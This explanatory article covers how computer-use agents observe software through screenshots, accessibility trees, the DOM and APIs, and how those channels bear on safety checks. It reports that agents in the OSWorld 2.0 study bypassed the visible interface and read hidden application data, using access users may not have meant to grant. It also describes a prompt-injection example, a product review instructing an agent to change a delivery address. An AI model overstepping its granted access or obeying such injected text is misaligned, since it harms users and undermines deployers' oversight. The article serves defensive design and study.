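# How computer-use agents observe software: screenshots, structured state and safety assurance

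## What a computer-use agent sees, and why the choice matters

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, through clicks and keystrokes or through structured commands. A user might ask in ordinary language for a repeat order of printer paper, and the agent places the order through the same website or desktop program that a person would use. This is useful because much software has no interface for other programs. *Build production agents with computer use*, an announcement from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, presents as a main benefit that an agent working from a picture of the screen can operate applications that were not built for automation.

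An agent can get the state of the software from a picture of the screen or by other routes. These routes are called observation channels, and whoever deploys the agent has to choose one or more. The choice affects how many applications the agent can handle and how much the deployer can check about what the agent saw and did.

### The loop

The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot operate a computer directly. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, captures the state of the software, passes it to the model, carries out the action the model picks, and repeats the cycle.

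OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes how an agent works from screenshots. The developer sends a task, and the model returns a list of actions such as clicks, scrolling or typing, though the first turn often contains only a request for a screenshot. The harness runs the actions in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents much the same cycle for Claude and calls it the "agent loop". In both designs one turn can carry several actions, so a model may click a field, type an address and press Enter based on a single screenshot.

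Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, write the agent as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c)

The vertical bar reads "given". The symbols stand for the following:

- aₜ is the action at step t, such as a click, a keystroke or a command.
- hₜ is the agent's internal state, which it carries over from earlier steps: past observations, notes, a half-finished plan.
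- oₜ is the partial observation, whatever the channel delivers at step t.
- g is the user's goal.
- c is the set of constraints, such as "draft the message, do not send it" or a spending limit.

Two things in this notation matter for safety. First, the constraints c are inputs to the model, so it can receive a constraint and still break it. Enforcing a constraint requires a check outside the model. Second, the observation is partial. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a test environment made of working websites that researchers host themselves, distinguishes the observation oₜ from the state sₜ, the full condition of the site including its database. An action moves the site from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the agent then receives oₜ₊₁, never sₜ₊₁ itself. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In an online shop, the state includes the stock level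 and whether the card payment has already gone through. If a fact is missing from oₜ, and neither memory nor the user's instructions supply it, it cannot influence the next action.

### The channels

A screenshot is an image of the rendered screen, a grid of colour values. A screenshot-only agent has no other view of the software. To click something, it has to specify a point, for instance 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. Finding the element that an intended action refers to is called grounding. If the harness shrinks the image before sending it, it must scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking, and this arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Reliable pointing is fairly recent. When Anthropic released its first computer-use tool in October 2024, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not give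 coordinates on a screenshot.

Numbered marks avoid the pointing problem. Software draws a number over each element that the agent can click, and the model picks a number, so grounding becomes a multiple-choice question. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea in text: each element carries an identifier, as in "[1582] Add to Cart", and the model returns a click on 1582. Both versions need a list of elements, which comes either from structure that the application exposes or from a program that guesses which parts of the picture are elements.

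Text recognition is one such kind of guessing, since it turns pixels back into characters. Screen parsers go further by drawing boxes around likely controls and captioning icons, which turns the image into a list of elements. According to Chen and colleagues, this keeps the generality of images while identifying some elements the agent can act on, but the model can reason confidently from a list that contains parsing errors.

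The remaining channels use information that the software itself supplies. The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's internal tree of a page. It contains objects for all the markup's elements, attributes and text, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers. From the DOM the browser builds a second structure, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive technology. Each entry has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (ticked or unticked, expanded or collapsed). Desktop programs can supply similar information through the operating system. The harness passes the tree to the model as text, with one line and a reference for each element. In Playwright, a browser-automation framework, a submit button appears as `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, and the agent clicks it by returning `e12`.

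Application programming interfaces (APIs) and the command line bypass the screen. An API accepts requests in a fixed format, such as a query for the last five orders, and returns records. A command line takes typed commands and returns text. "Structured state" covers any machine-readable description, including the accessibility tree, the DOM and the records an API returns.

### One button in three channels

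Take an invented checkout page with a green button marked "Place order". In the page's markup, the button might look like this:

```
<button id="po-7" class="btn-green"
        aria-label="Place order, total $48.00">Place order</button>
```

In the accessibility tree, as text for the model, it becomes:

```
button "Place order, total $48.00" [ref_4]
```

In a screenshot, the button is a green rectangle with two words on it. The structured state words it differently, even though nothing has gone wrong. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft of the rules browsers use to name elements, gives a label that the page's author writes for assistive technology priority over the button's visible text. Here the hidden label is helpful because it contains the price, but it could also be out of date or deliberately wrong, and someone looking at the screen would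 not know.

The rest of the page shows how the three diverge:

| On the checkout page | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the button | "Place order" | "Place order, total $48.00" | Both |
| Position and colour | Visible | Usually absent | Only as style rules, which the browser must work out |
| Lettering inside a picture ("Sponsored") | Visible | Only if the author wrote a text alternative | Only if the author wrote a text alternative |
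| Cookie notice lying over the button | Visible, with the button gone from view | Button still listed | Both elements present |
| Terms further down the page | Absent until the agent scrolls | Listed | Present |
| Element that the page's styles switch off | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Fully transparent text | Invisible | Listed | Present |
| Whether the shop has recorded the order | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

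Several of these rows follow from how the W3C draft defines "hidden". Transparent text and elements that are off the screen or behind another object do not count as hidden, so they stay in the tree. Elements with the style `display:none` do count as hidden and are left out of the tree. In practice, the harness filters further. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude both the accessibility tree and screenshots of a web page, but its page-reading command returns only visible elements unless the model requests the rest.

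The difference described in the picture row has caused trouble in at least one demonstration. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, an explanatory guide for developers, describes an advertisement with a deceptive button and a "sponsored" label that was part of an image. The label appeared in the screenshot but not in the DOM information given to the agent.

Mistakes about the bottom row are the ones that cost money. A confirmation message is only text on the page, and a field can show a new delivery address that the shop has not yet saved. Confirming what happened requires checking the shop's own records. When WebArena scores a task that involves placing an order, its checking program verifies that an order exists, in some cases by querying the site's database. The agent being tested does not have this access. A deployer could build the same check into a live system if it runs the shop, but usually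 not if it sends the agent to other people's shops.

### Reach against control

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of channel as part of "observation binding", the connection of a trained model to a live source of observations at deployment. They describe the trade-off as "portability versus controllability". Screenshot-only deployments, they write, have the widest reach but are subject to ambiguity, latency and mixed-trust content. Ambiguity means that one picture can fit several states of the software. Latency means that the screen may change during the observation-to-action gap, the time between capturing an observation and acting on it. Mixed-trust content means that the shop's own button and a stranger's product review appear in the same image. They write that controlled environments such as WebArena reduce ambiguity by exposing cleaner state or more predictable execution.

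Portability is how many unmodified applications and platforms an agent can work with. Controllability is how far the deployer can determine and check what the agent sees and what its actions do. Controllability has an older meaning in control theory, where a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. An agent with an unrestricted command line can put a computer into almost any state, which makes the computer highly controllable in the older sense but leaves the deployer with very little control over the outcome.

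The paper is a survey that describes its analysis as "organizational and diagnostic", with no new benchmark and no formal safety proof. The trade-off is therefore a well-informed way of organizing other people's findings, and each side of it needs evidence from other sources.

A deployer makes separate decisions about how an agent observes software and who runs that software. WebArena can present the same page as a screenshot, a DOM tree or an accessibility tree, whichever the researcher selects. Its environment is controlled mostly because Zhou and colleagues host it themselves. They run their own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with scripts that reset everything to a fixed starting state. Even an agent that sees only screenshots therefore avoids the CAPTCHAs and unannounced changes of the live web. An agent that reads the DOM of an unfamiliar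 live site gets structured data, but somebody else controls the page and can change it at any time.

The three problems also affect structured state. Anthropic warns in its browser documentation that references to elements expire when the page navigates or its DOM changes materially, and that everything a page supplies is untrusted input, including text from the tree. The argument for structured state is that these problems are easier to detect and contain when elements have names and references. It also depends on the structure being available, which varies a good deal between applications, and on the deployed agent getting the same channel that its developers tested.

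### Looking and acting are separate choices

An agent receives information through an observation channel and acts through a separate action channel, and the two need not match. Slides from ServiceNow (2024), the business-software company behind a set of web-agent tests called WorkArena, show that an agent may observe a page as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It may act by using an element's identifier, mouse coordinates, or a line of Python that finds the "Search" label and clicks it.

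Current products combine different ways of observing and acting. OpenAI describes a harness in which the model looks at screenshots and writes short scripts to operate the page. Anthropic's quick-start example for its screenshot tool also gives the model a command line and a text editor. An agent could therefore view a screenshot of a checkout page and place the order through a script, or read the accessibility tree and click at a pair of coordinates. The term "screenshot-only" describes how an agent observes software, but doesn't specify which tools it can use to act.

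The action channel also carries risks. Chen and colleagues point out that clicks work almost anywhere but depend on precise grounding and stable timing, while commands and API calls are often easier to log but put more authority into a single step. A script that loops over a shopping list can place forty orders before anyone checks. Even a single click on "Place order" spends the user's money.

### Injection, attack rates and assurance

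Prompt injection is text or imagery placed in what an agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user. On the checkout page, it might be a product review that ends with an instruction to change the delivery address before ordering. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such instructions and runs classifiers over what the tools return, but acknowledges in its documentation that Claude will sometimes follow them even when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI tells developers to treat only direct instructions from the user as permission, whatever the screen displays, and to have the agent ask for confirmation immediately before a financial transaction. The harness must enforce these rules for them to be limits, because the model can fail to follow a rule that is only written in its prompt.

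Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, as each study defines it. One study may count a click on a planted link as success and another only a completed theft, in which case their percentages are not comparable. A rate per attempt can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If a planted review works 8% of the time and an attacker gets ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

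Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a deployed system will stay within stated limits of harm. It starts from a specific claim, such as that the agent will never complete a purchase above $50 without the user's approval. A low attack success rate supports that claim only for the attacks tested. The harness can also enforce the limit with a few lines of ordinary code that read the total from structured state before any click on "Place order" and stop the action if the total is too high. This check works even if the model is mistaken or has been manipulated, provided that the total it reads is the amount the shop will charge and the agent has no other way to buy. With a screenshot alone, the harness would first have to extract the total from the image with text recognition or a second model, either of which could also misread the page.

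## Which applications each channel can reach

A harness can use structured state to stop an order above $50 only if the application exposes the order's total. Screenshots require much less of the application. A computer has to produce a finished picture to show anything on a display, and the harness can copy that picture regardless of who wrote the program or when. Screenshots therefore work on a twenty-year-old accounting package, a game, a map drawn by a script, or a window that shows another computer's desktop.

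*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, includes the last of these. It has 300 tasks on Windows, Ubuntu (a version of Linux), macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In twelve of them, a program called scrcpy displays an Android phone in a window on a Windows or Ubuntu desktop. The agent works on both devices from one picture of the desktop and moves files between them with mouse and keyboard. The desktop receives the phone's screen as video, so its accessibility tree would list the window but not the phone's buttons, which exist as elements only on the phone.

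Agents can take screenshots only under certain conditions. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for its desktop agent, the computer must be awake with the Claude app open. On a Mac, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, must first grant it permission to record the screen. The agents' developers also block some applications as a matter of policy, although screenshots could capture them. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and OpenAI keeps Codex from automating terminal programs or Codex itself, because that could bypass its security policies.

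### Where structured state runs out

An accessibility tree contains only what an application's developers, or the toolkit they used, put into it. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several resulting gaps. Custom-drawn content may have no elements in the tree. For instance, a script on a web page can draw a cinema's seating plan on a canvas, a blank rectangle that the browser treats as a single element. A screenshot shows seat 14C, but the tree may hold one entry for the whole plan. Elements also do not always correspond one to one with the visible controls.

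Virtualized lists cause a less obvious gap. To save memory, many programs create only the rows of a long list that are on screen or close to it, so an old order in a purchase history has no element in the tree until someone scrolls to it. A screenshot omits the order too, but because the tree usually includes off-screen content, an agent reading it can more easily conclude that the order never existed.

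Anthropic's browser documentation lists similar trouble spots: canvases, embedded video, remote desktops, heavily virtualized lists and cross-origin iframes. A cross-origin iframe is an embedded web page that comes from a different site than the page around it, as a card-payment form often does. Anthropic advises using element references wherever the page has a usable tree, and falling back on screenshots and coordinates for content that the tree doesn't describe.

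Outside the browser, each operating system supplies the tree in its own way. Shen and colleagues list two interfaces for Windows (UI Automation and Microsoft Active Accessibility), one for macOS, one for the GNOME desktop on Ubuntu, and separate sources for Android and iOS. Their software converts the output of each into a common record with an identifier, a type, the visible text, a few flags and a position on the screen. This removes the differences in format, but someone has to build and maintain an adapter for each system. The conversion can't supply a name that the application never provided, and Shen and colleagues note that coverage and noise still vary by platform.

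The other structured channels reach fewer applications. The DOM covers only web pages, and an API is available only where a company has built one and gives the agent access. Where these channels are available, they can provide more information than a screenshot. Shen and colleagues offer terminal output as an optional channel because the text of a long log may not be fully recoverable from screenshots.

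### How many elements have a description

Applications commonly fall between having a complete tree and having no tree. Their elements are present, but some have no name. An unnamed button still has a position and a type, so an agent can press it but has to guess what it does.

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how often this happens in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico, collected in 2017, holds 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, records people carrying out tasks step by step. The study used ten of AndroidControl's twenty published parts, and those ten contain 7,623 demonstrations and 49,822 screen observations from about 700 identifiable apps.

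Android developers can attach a content description to an element, a short name for things that show no text of their own. The study first defines which elements need one:

needs(e) = ¬exempt(e) ∧ t(e) = ∅ ∧ (image(e) ∨ interactive(e))

Here e is an element and t(e) its visible text. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or", and ∅ means "empty". Layout containers and embedded web pages are exempt. An element is interactive if it responds to a tap or a long press, or if it is a button or an input control. In words, an element needs a description if it is not exempt, shows no text, and is either an image or something the user can operate. Coverage for a set of elements P is then

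C(P) = |{e ∈ P : needs(e) ∧ d(e) ≠ ∅}| / |{e ∈ P : needs(e)}|

where d(e) is the content description and the outer bars count the elements in a set. Suppose a screen has a button reading "Pay now", a basket icon, an empty search box and a product photo. The button shows text, so it drops out. If only the basket icon has a description, coverage is one in three.

The program parsed 17,373,614 elements. It discarded those that were invisible, had no area or needed no description, which left 1,965,129. The percentages are based on these remaining elements.

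| Elements needing a description | Described in Rico (2017) | Described in AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, are the least likely to have a name in both collections. A text field can also carry a hint, the grey prompt that disappears when someone types, and a screen reader may announce it as the name. Counting hints as names raises the share of named inputs in AndroidControl from 27.21% to 30.99%. Rico has no data on hints. An agent that reads only the tree may confuse two unnamed fields and, for example, type the delivery address where the billing address belongs.

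The study counts a description as uninformative if it only names the type of control ("button"), repeats an internal identifier, or consists of just a single character or a number. These make up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. Treating them as missing lowers coverage to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl. The rule uses a keyword list, so it still counts a fluent description of the wrong function as informative.

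Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against reading the table as seven years of progress, because the collections differ in how their makers chose the apps and captured the screens, and in the version of Android. AndroidControl's makers picked apps that suited task demonstrations, and those apps are probably better maintained than Rico's broader selection. The gap of 39.5 percentage points is therefore a difference between two datasets. It stays between 29.6 and 40.2 points under five versions of the coding rules.

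Both coverage figures are lower bounds. The tree doesn't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, so the denominator includes pictures that need no description. When two of the researchers coded 300 elements by hand, they agreed closely overall (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for label status), and more than half of their disagreements were about whether an image was decorative or meaningful. The headline figures also don't count spoken names that an element gets from an associated label or from text inside it.

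However, the bound applies only to elements in the tree. The study's percentages exclude controls that an app draws itself without a corresponding element, as well as the contents of embedded web pages. The share of everything visible on a phone that an agent could find by name may therefore be lower than those percentages. High ratings don't indicate better labelling either. In Rico, apps rated above 4.5 had 17.61% coverage, slightly less than the 19.38% for apps rated below 3.5.

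These numbers are for Android and don't transfer to Windows, macOS, Linux or the web, where different developers supply the trees through different interfaces. Someone deploying an agent on a particular desktop program can get a more useful figure by running the same count on it, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have released their code and the formula uses only the tree.

### Demonstrations favour described elements

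The same study looked at which elements people touched while recording the AndroidControl tasks. The recordings store only coordinates, so the researchers matched each tap to the innermost element containing that point, or to its nearest clickable parent. They then compared 26,205 touched elements with about 3.6 million others on the same screens.

Among tappable graphics without text, 70% of the elements people touched had a description, compared with about 61% of the rest, a difference of 9.0 points. About 5.5 of those points arise because the tasks led people to screens with better-described icons, and the other 3.5 because people touched icons that were better described than others on the same screen. Among all elements that need a description, however, touched elements were 2.7 points less likely to have one. This broader comparison is less informative because the touched elements are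 mostly clickable, while the rest include many pictures that can't be tapped.

In a test built from these recordings, the icons an agent has to operate are therefore somewhat easier to identify from the tree than the ones around them. An agent that later follows the same common paths through the same apps will find similar targets, but the test may overstate the ability of one that has to change an obscure setting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest reporting success separately for described and undescribed targets, because an agent that succeeds only on described targets can have the same average as one that is moderately successful on both.

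They also checked whether tasks take longer on poorly described screens and found no association once they measured description coverage on the first screen inside the app. But the demonstrators were people looking at a display, and a missing description may not slow down someone who can see the icon, so the result doesn't show whether missing descriptions slow an agent that reads the tree.

### Why OS-Omni gives its agents screenshots

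OS-Omni can supply screenshots, accessibility trees or both. Shen and colleagues chose screenshots for their main results because screenshots are available on all six platforms and give every agent the same kind of input. They say trees depend on the platform and the application and may be incomplete or missing. They also point to a wider move in research towards agents that work from images. They reserve trees for debugging and for experiments that compare channels.

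This reasoning is good for a benchmark, which needs results that are comparable across an iPhone and a Windows PC. It is weaker for a company that wants to automate one well-labelled web application, because portability has no value to a company that never changes platform.

Like WebArena, OS-Omni scores tasks from structured state that the agents don't get. The agents work from screenshots, while the scoring programs open the saved documents and read the applications' databases. For 180 of the 300 tasks, the researchers use applications they wrote, including a shop and a bank, so that they can control the starting data and inspect the records afterwards.

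Screenshots are available on every platform, but agents that rely on them don't perform equally well on every platform. With screenshots alone, Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the Linux tasks and 18.8% of the iOS tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% and 41.7%. People who hadn't seen the tasks before completed about 75% on both platforms. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, which could be touch controls, the models' training or something else. Deployers therefore can't treat a good score on one platform as evidence about another, even when the observation channel is the same.

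### What the main products use

Commercial products that can reach an application in several ways tend to leave the screen until last. Anthropic describes a fixed order for Claude Cowork, which its *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) summarizes as "the most precise tool first". Claude first looks for a connector, a link to a service such as Gmail or Slack that exchanges data directly. If there is none, it may use a browser, and it turns to the screen when neither will do. Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons. Fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them by clicking through Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

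Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a slightly longer list. It starts with a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools and data, followed by the command line for shell tasks and the Chrome browser for web tasks. The agent controls the screen, which Anthropic calls "the broadest and slowest" option, only for what remains, such as design tools, hardware control panels and proprietary programs without an API.

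Developers who build their own agents on Claude choose the channel themselves. For tasks that stay within web pages, Anthropic recommends its browser tool over the screenshot-based desktop tool. One reason to read a page's tree before taking a screenshot is cost. Developers pay for a model's input by the token, and the tree of a typical page often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot.

OpenAI's preferences are similar. It advises Codex users to choose a plugin or an MCP server for data access and repeatable operations, and computer use when Codex has to inspect or operate an application visually. OpenAI notes that if a user names an application that has a plugin, Codex may use the plugin without being asked. ChatGPT can also use a browser running on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says it may use a connected app or plugin instead when that can complete the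 task directly. The ChatGPT desktop app has three further routes, one each for desktop programs, a built-in browser and the user's own Chrome.

OpenAI presents developers with three set-ups, without ranking them overall: the built-in screenshot loop, the team's existing automation harness, and a harness in which the model writes scripts. OpenAI considers scripts, which can also inspect the DOM, often the better fit for work with loops or conditions. Screenshot-only operation is still supported. In an example from a newer edition of OpenAI's guide, GPT-6.2 Sol finds a parcel's pickup code using only screenshots and left clicks.

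What Codex observes inside a desktop program is less clear. According to OpenAI's documentation for the Mac version, the Screen Recording permission lets Codex see an application, and the Accessibility permission lets it click and type. A reviewer for MacStories, in *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature I’ve Ever Tested*, writes that Codex can "see" more inside applications than agents based on screenshots, and that it uses screenshots and coordinates only as a fallback. The accounts are compatible, because the Accessibility permission also lets a Mac program read the accessibility tree, but the claim that screenshots are only a fallback is the reviewer's. The review covers only the Mac, and OpenAI says Codex now works on Windows too.

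There is less evidence about Google and Microsoft. Google has built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Search Engine Journal presents it as a way to automate older applications that have a graphical interface but no API. According to the article, Google's safety advice includes logging screenshots and the actions the model suggests. This suggests that the model uses a visual channel, but not whether it prefers that channel to others. Hybrid Computer Use, a system by Wang and colleagues from Microsoft's research division, lets a model choose among code, accessibility data and the screen at each step. Because it is a research system, it doesn't show which channels Microsoft's commercial products use.

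With a fixed order of preference, the agent falls back on the screen in applications that expose little structure, so any check that reads structured state tends to be unavailable there too. A product's safety on tasks that go through connectors is no evidence that it is safe when it falls back on the screen. A deployer who relies on a structured-state check has to block the fallback for those applications, which Cowork allows through a list of forbidden apps, and accept that the agent will be unable to do some of the work.

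### Getting applications to expose more

Several efforts aim to give agents more structure to read, though some only make existing structure easier to obtain. In July 2026 Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, introduced an endpoint that returns the accessibility tree of a rendered page (Cloudflare, 2026). The endpoint saves developers from running their own browser, but a button without a name on the page will also have no name in the tree.

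Other approaches, such as connectors and MCP servers for whole services, require an application's owner to build something new. For individual web pages, OpenAI has introduced "site tools", functions that a website supplies and ChatGPT can call, for example to update a shopping cart. The tools act on the page the user has open, within the user's signed-in session. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would give pages a common way to declare such functions to any agent. An agent can make a call such as "add two boxes of A4 paper" without searching for a button, and a harness can inspect the record of the call before the action goes through.

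Site tools also weaken human control over the agent. OpenAI warns that they may expose functions not otherwise present on the page and create new risks of data theft and prompt injection. A person watching the page might see no button or menu that corresponds to what the agent is doing.

OpenAI leaves each website to decide which tools to provide, and the selection can differ between pages of the same site. The history of accessibility descriptions suggests that adoption could be slow. Researchers have argued for a decade that developers should write these descriptions, which take a few words per icon and help people who can't otherwise use the software. Yet in the better of the two Android collections, about 43% of the elements that needed a description still had none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hope that agent developers, who now want these descriptions too, will bring commercial incentives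 that accessibility advocates rarely had.

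## Ambiguity: what an observation leaves undetermined

An observation can reach the agent intact and still fit more than one situation. Suppose an agent has typed a new delivery address into an online account and now has to click "Save". It may click a few pixels outside the button, or click the "Save" button for the payment card instead. It may also click the right button when it should have done something else, because the screen didn't show that the site had already saved the address or was still checking the postcode.

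Imprecise location, wrong identification and hidden state have different remedies. More exact pointing fixes a click that misses its target. Choosing the wrong button is an error about what the elements are or what the user wants, so more exact pointing doesn't help. Resolving hidden state requires information that the current observation doesn't contain, so better image recognition can't supply it.

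### Missed clicks and wrong targets

Researchers measure the first two problems with grounding benchmarks. A model gets one screenshot and one instruction, and its answer is correct if it is a point inside the target element. The usual test for dense professional software is ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 samples from 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). The applications cover computer-aided design (CAD), office work and scientific analysis, among other uses.

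The scores below come from *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026), *BiGrounder* (2026) and *AutoGUIWorld* (2026). Different teams ran the tests with different set-ups, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's own.

| System | Type | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose model | 92.7% |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | General-purpose model that sees enlarged crops | 87.9% |
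| GroundCascade | Specialist models that check each other | 85.3% |
| Indeed-UI-32B with zoom | Specialist model | 82.7% |
| BiGrounder-4B | Small specialist model | 66.6% |
| AGW-35B | Open model with extra training on generated interfaces | 57.1% |

Other tests are harder. UI-Vision has 5,479 instructions for desktop software, and the best GroundCascade variant reaches 72.3% on it. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a method that gets only 44.7% on UI-Vision. GroundCascade scores 88.4% on OSWorld-G-Refined, but that score covers only the 510 requests whose target is visible. It excludes 54 requests for an element that isn't on the screen, where the right answer is not to click.

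Much of the difficulty comes from icons. AGW-35B finds 72.0% of the text targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but only 32.9% of the icons. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* describes a method that looks more closely at parts of the screen, which raised one model's icon accuracy from 14.1% to 40.6% in CAD programs and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office programs.

Agents sometimes miss the right target and sometimes choose the wrong one. A grounding score doesn't distinguish these errors, because a point two pixels outside the button counts the same as a point on the other side of the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent, as an example of how an agent can identify the right element and still fail because of a small spatial error.

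The error analysis by Phoulady and Phoulady makes it possible to roughly separate the two kinds of error. Their system asks a model for a point on the full screenshot, cuts out a region half as wide and half as high around that point, enlarges it and asks again. If the two answers differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the system accepts the second one. Otherwise it consults another model. On ScreenSpot-Pro it accepted 1,191 answers at this first check, and 117 of them were wrong. In 43 of the 117, the target lay entirely outside the enlarged region, so the model's first guess was at least a quarter of the screen's width or height away, which is far enough to count as a wrong target. In another 72, the target lay inside the region, so the error could be of either kind.

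The second look, at an enlarged crop, corrected 184 of the main model's full-screen errors but made 42 correct answers wrong, since a crop can cut off the toolbar or panel needed to distinguish two similar icons.

A harness can also treat disagreement between the two answers as a warning. When they disagreed, the main model's second answer was wrong 40.3% of the time, compared with 9.8% when they agreed. A harness could therefore stop and ask the user before a risky click when the answers disagree. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a click is safe, because about one in ten answers was still wrong when the two agreed.

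Structured state largely prevents missed clicks because the agent returns an element's reference instead of a point on the screen, but the agent can still pick the wrong reference.

### When two states look the same

Hidden state includes ordinary facts. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), a paper about a tool layer for desktop agents, points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button, or which control will receive the next keystrokes. Designers often hint at these facts by greying out a button or drawing a cursor, and an accessibility tree can record them explicitly. Other facts may be missing from both the screenshot and the tree, such as whether the shop has saved the typed address or whether an upload is still running in another program.

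*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, writes the observation as o = Ω(s), where s is the full state and Ω maps it to what the agent's observation channel transmits. In the strict sense, an observation is ambiguous when two different states, s₁ and s₂, both produce it, so that Ω(s₁) = Ω(s₂).

If the two states also call for different actions, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose the address form looks exactly the same before and after saving, and that on the occasions when an agent sees this screen, the form is saved 90% of the time and unsaved 10% of the time. If it is saved, the agent should close it. If it is unsaved, the agent should click "Save". An agent that has only this screen to go on must behave the same way in both cases. Let q be the probability that it closes the form. Then

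P(error) = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

The error is smallest, at 10%, when q = 1 and the agent always closes the form. An agent that closes the form nine times out of ten, to match the odds, has an error rate of 18%. In general, if the more common state has probability p, no policy can get its error rate below 1 − p without further information, even with a perfect model.

The argument holds only if the two states need different actions. If saving twice does no harm, the agent can always click "Save" and then close the form, so the floor disappears. The agent can't safely repeat "Place order" in the same way unless the shop recognizes duplicate orders.

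The floor also gives every error the same weight. Suppose losing the new address does more than nine times as much harm as a needless click on "Save". The agent then does the least harm by saving every time, even though it is wrong in 90% of cases by the strict count.

### What memory or another look can recover

An agent that remembers clicking "Save" and seeing a confirmation can tell the saved state from the unsaved one. If it remembers only the click, it can't be sure, because the click may have missed. Most agent frameworks keep only the latest screenshots, and Hu and colleagues set the limit at 20 in their tests. With that limit, an agent that saw a confirmation at step 5 no longer has a record of it at step 30 unless it wrote a note.

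Otherwise the agent can look again, for example by opening the account's address list in a second tab. If this check gives the right answer 98% of the time in either state, an agent that follows it errs in 2% of cases instead of 10%. A check that is right only 85% of the time wouldn't reduce errors. It would correctly report "unsaved" in 8.5% of all cases and wrongly report it in 13.5%, so even after such a report the form would more likely be saved. With these odds, a check has to be right more than 90% of the time to be more accurate than assuming the form was saved. A check can also change what it is meant to examine. Reloading the form, for instance, could erase an unsaved address.

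### Hidden state in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from screenshots on 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Newer models do better, but it is uncertain by how much. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion, while Wang and colleagues cite an official result of 31.4%. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, warns that published scores come from different benchmark releases, step limits and graders.

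The error analysis by Yuan and colleagues covers three older models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. They tagged each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains, from a list of ten, and recorded whether the agent handled each one, failed because of it, or never reached it. The last label prevents the common mistake of blaming a failure on a difficulty the agent did not encounter.

The agents did worst when the task depended on state missing from the instruction. They had trouble inferring unstated facts, keeping track of many items, deciding between conflicting records and noticing requirements that changed during the task. Forty-three of the 108 tasks involve an unstated fact. In one, an expense claim needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly because they lose track of constraints, guess when they should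 ask, and skip checks, rather than because they lack basic clicking and coding skills.

Few of these failures are unavoidable in the way the 10% floor is. Two people completed each task before it entered the benchmark, so the necessary information was available somewhere, or the agent could get it by asking a simulated user. The agents either didn't look for it or found it and then lost it. In a task about a visa document, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. All the models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing their own errors.

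Yuan and colleagues reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents extracted hidden application state in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. One method was to read an application's internal data through the browser's programming interfaces. Bypassing the interface can resolve an ambiguity, but it uses access the user may not have meant to grant.

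### How errors add up over a task

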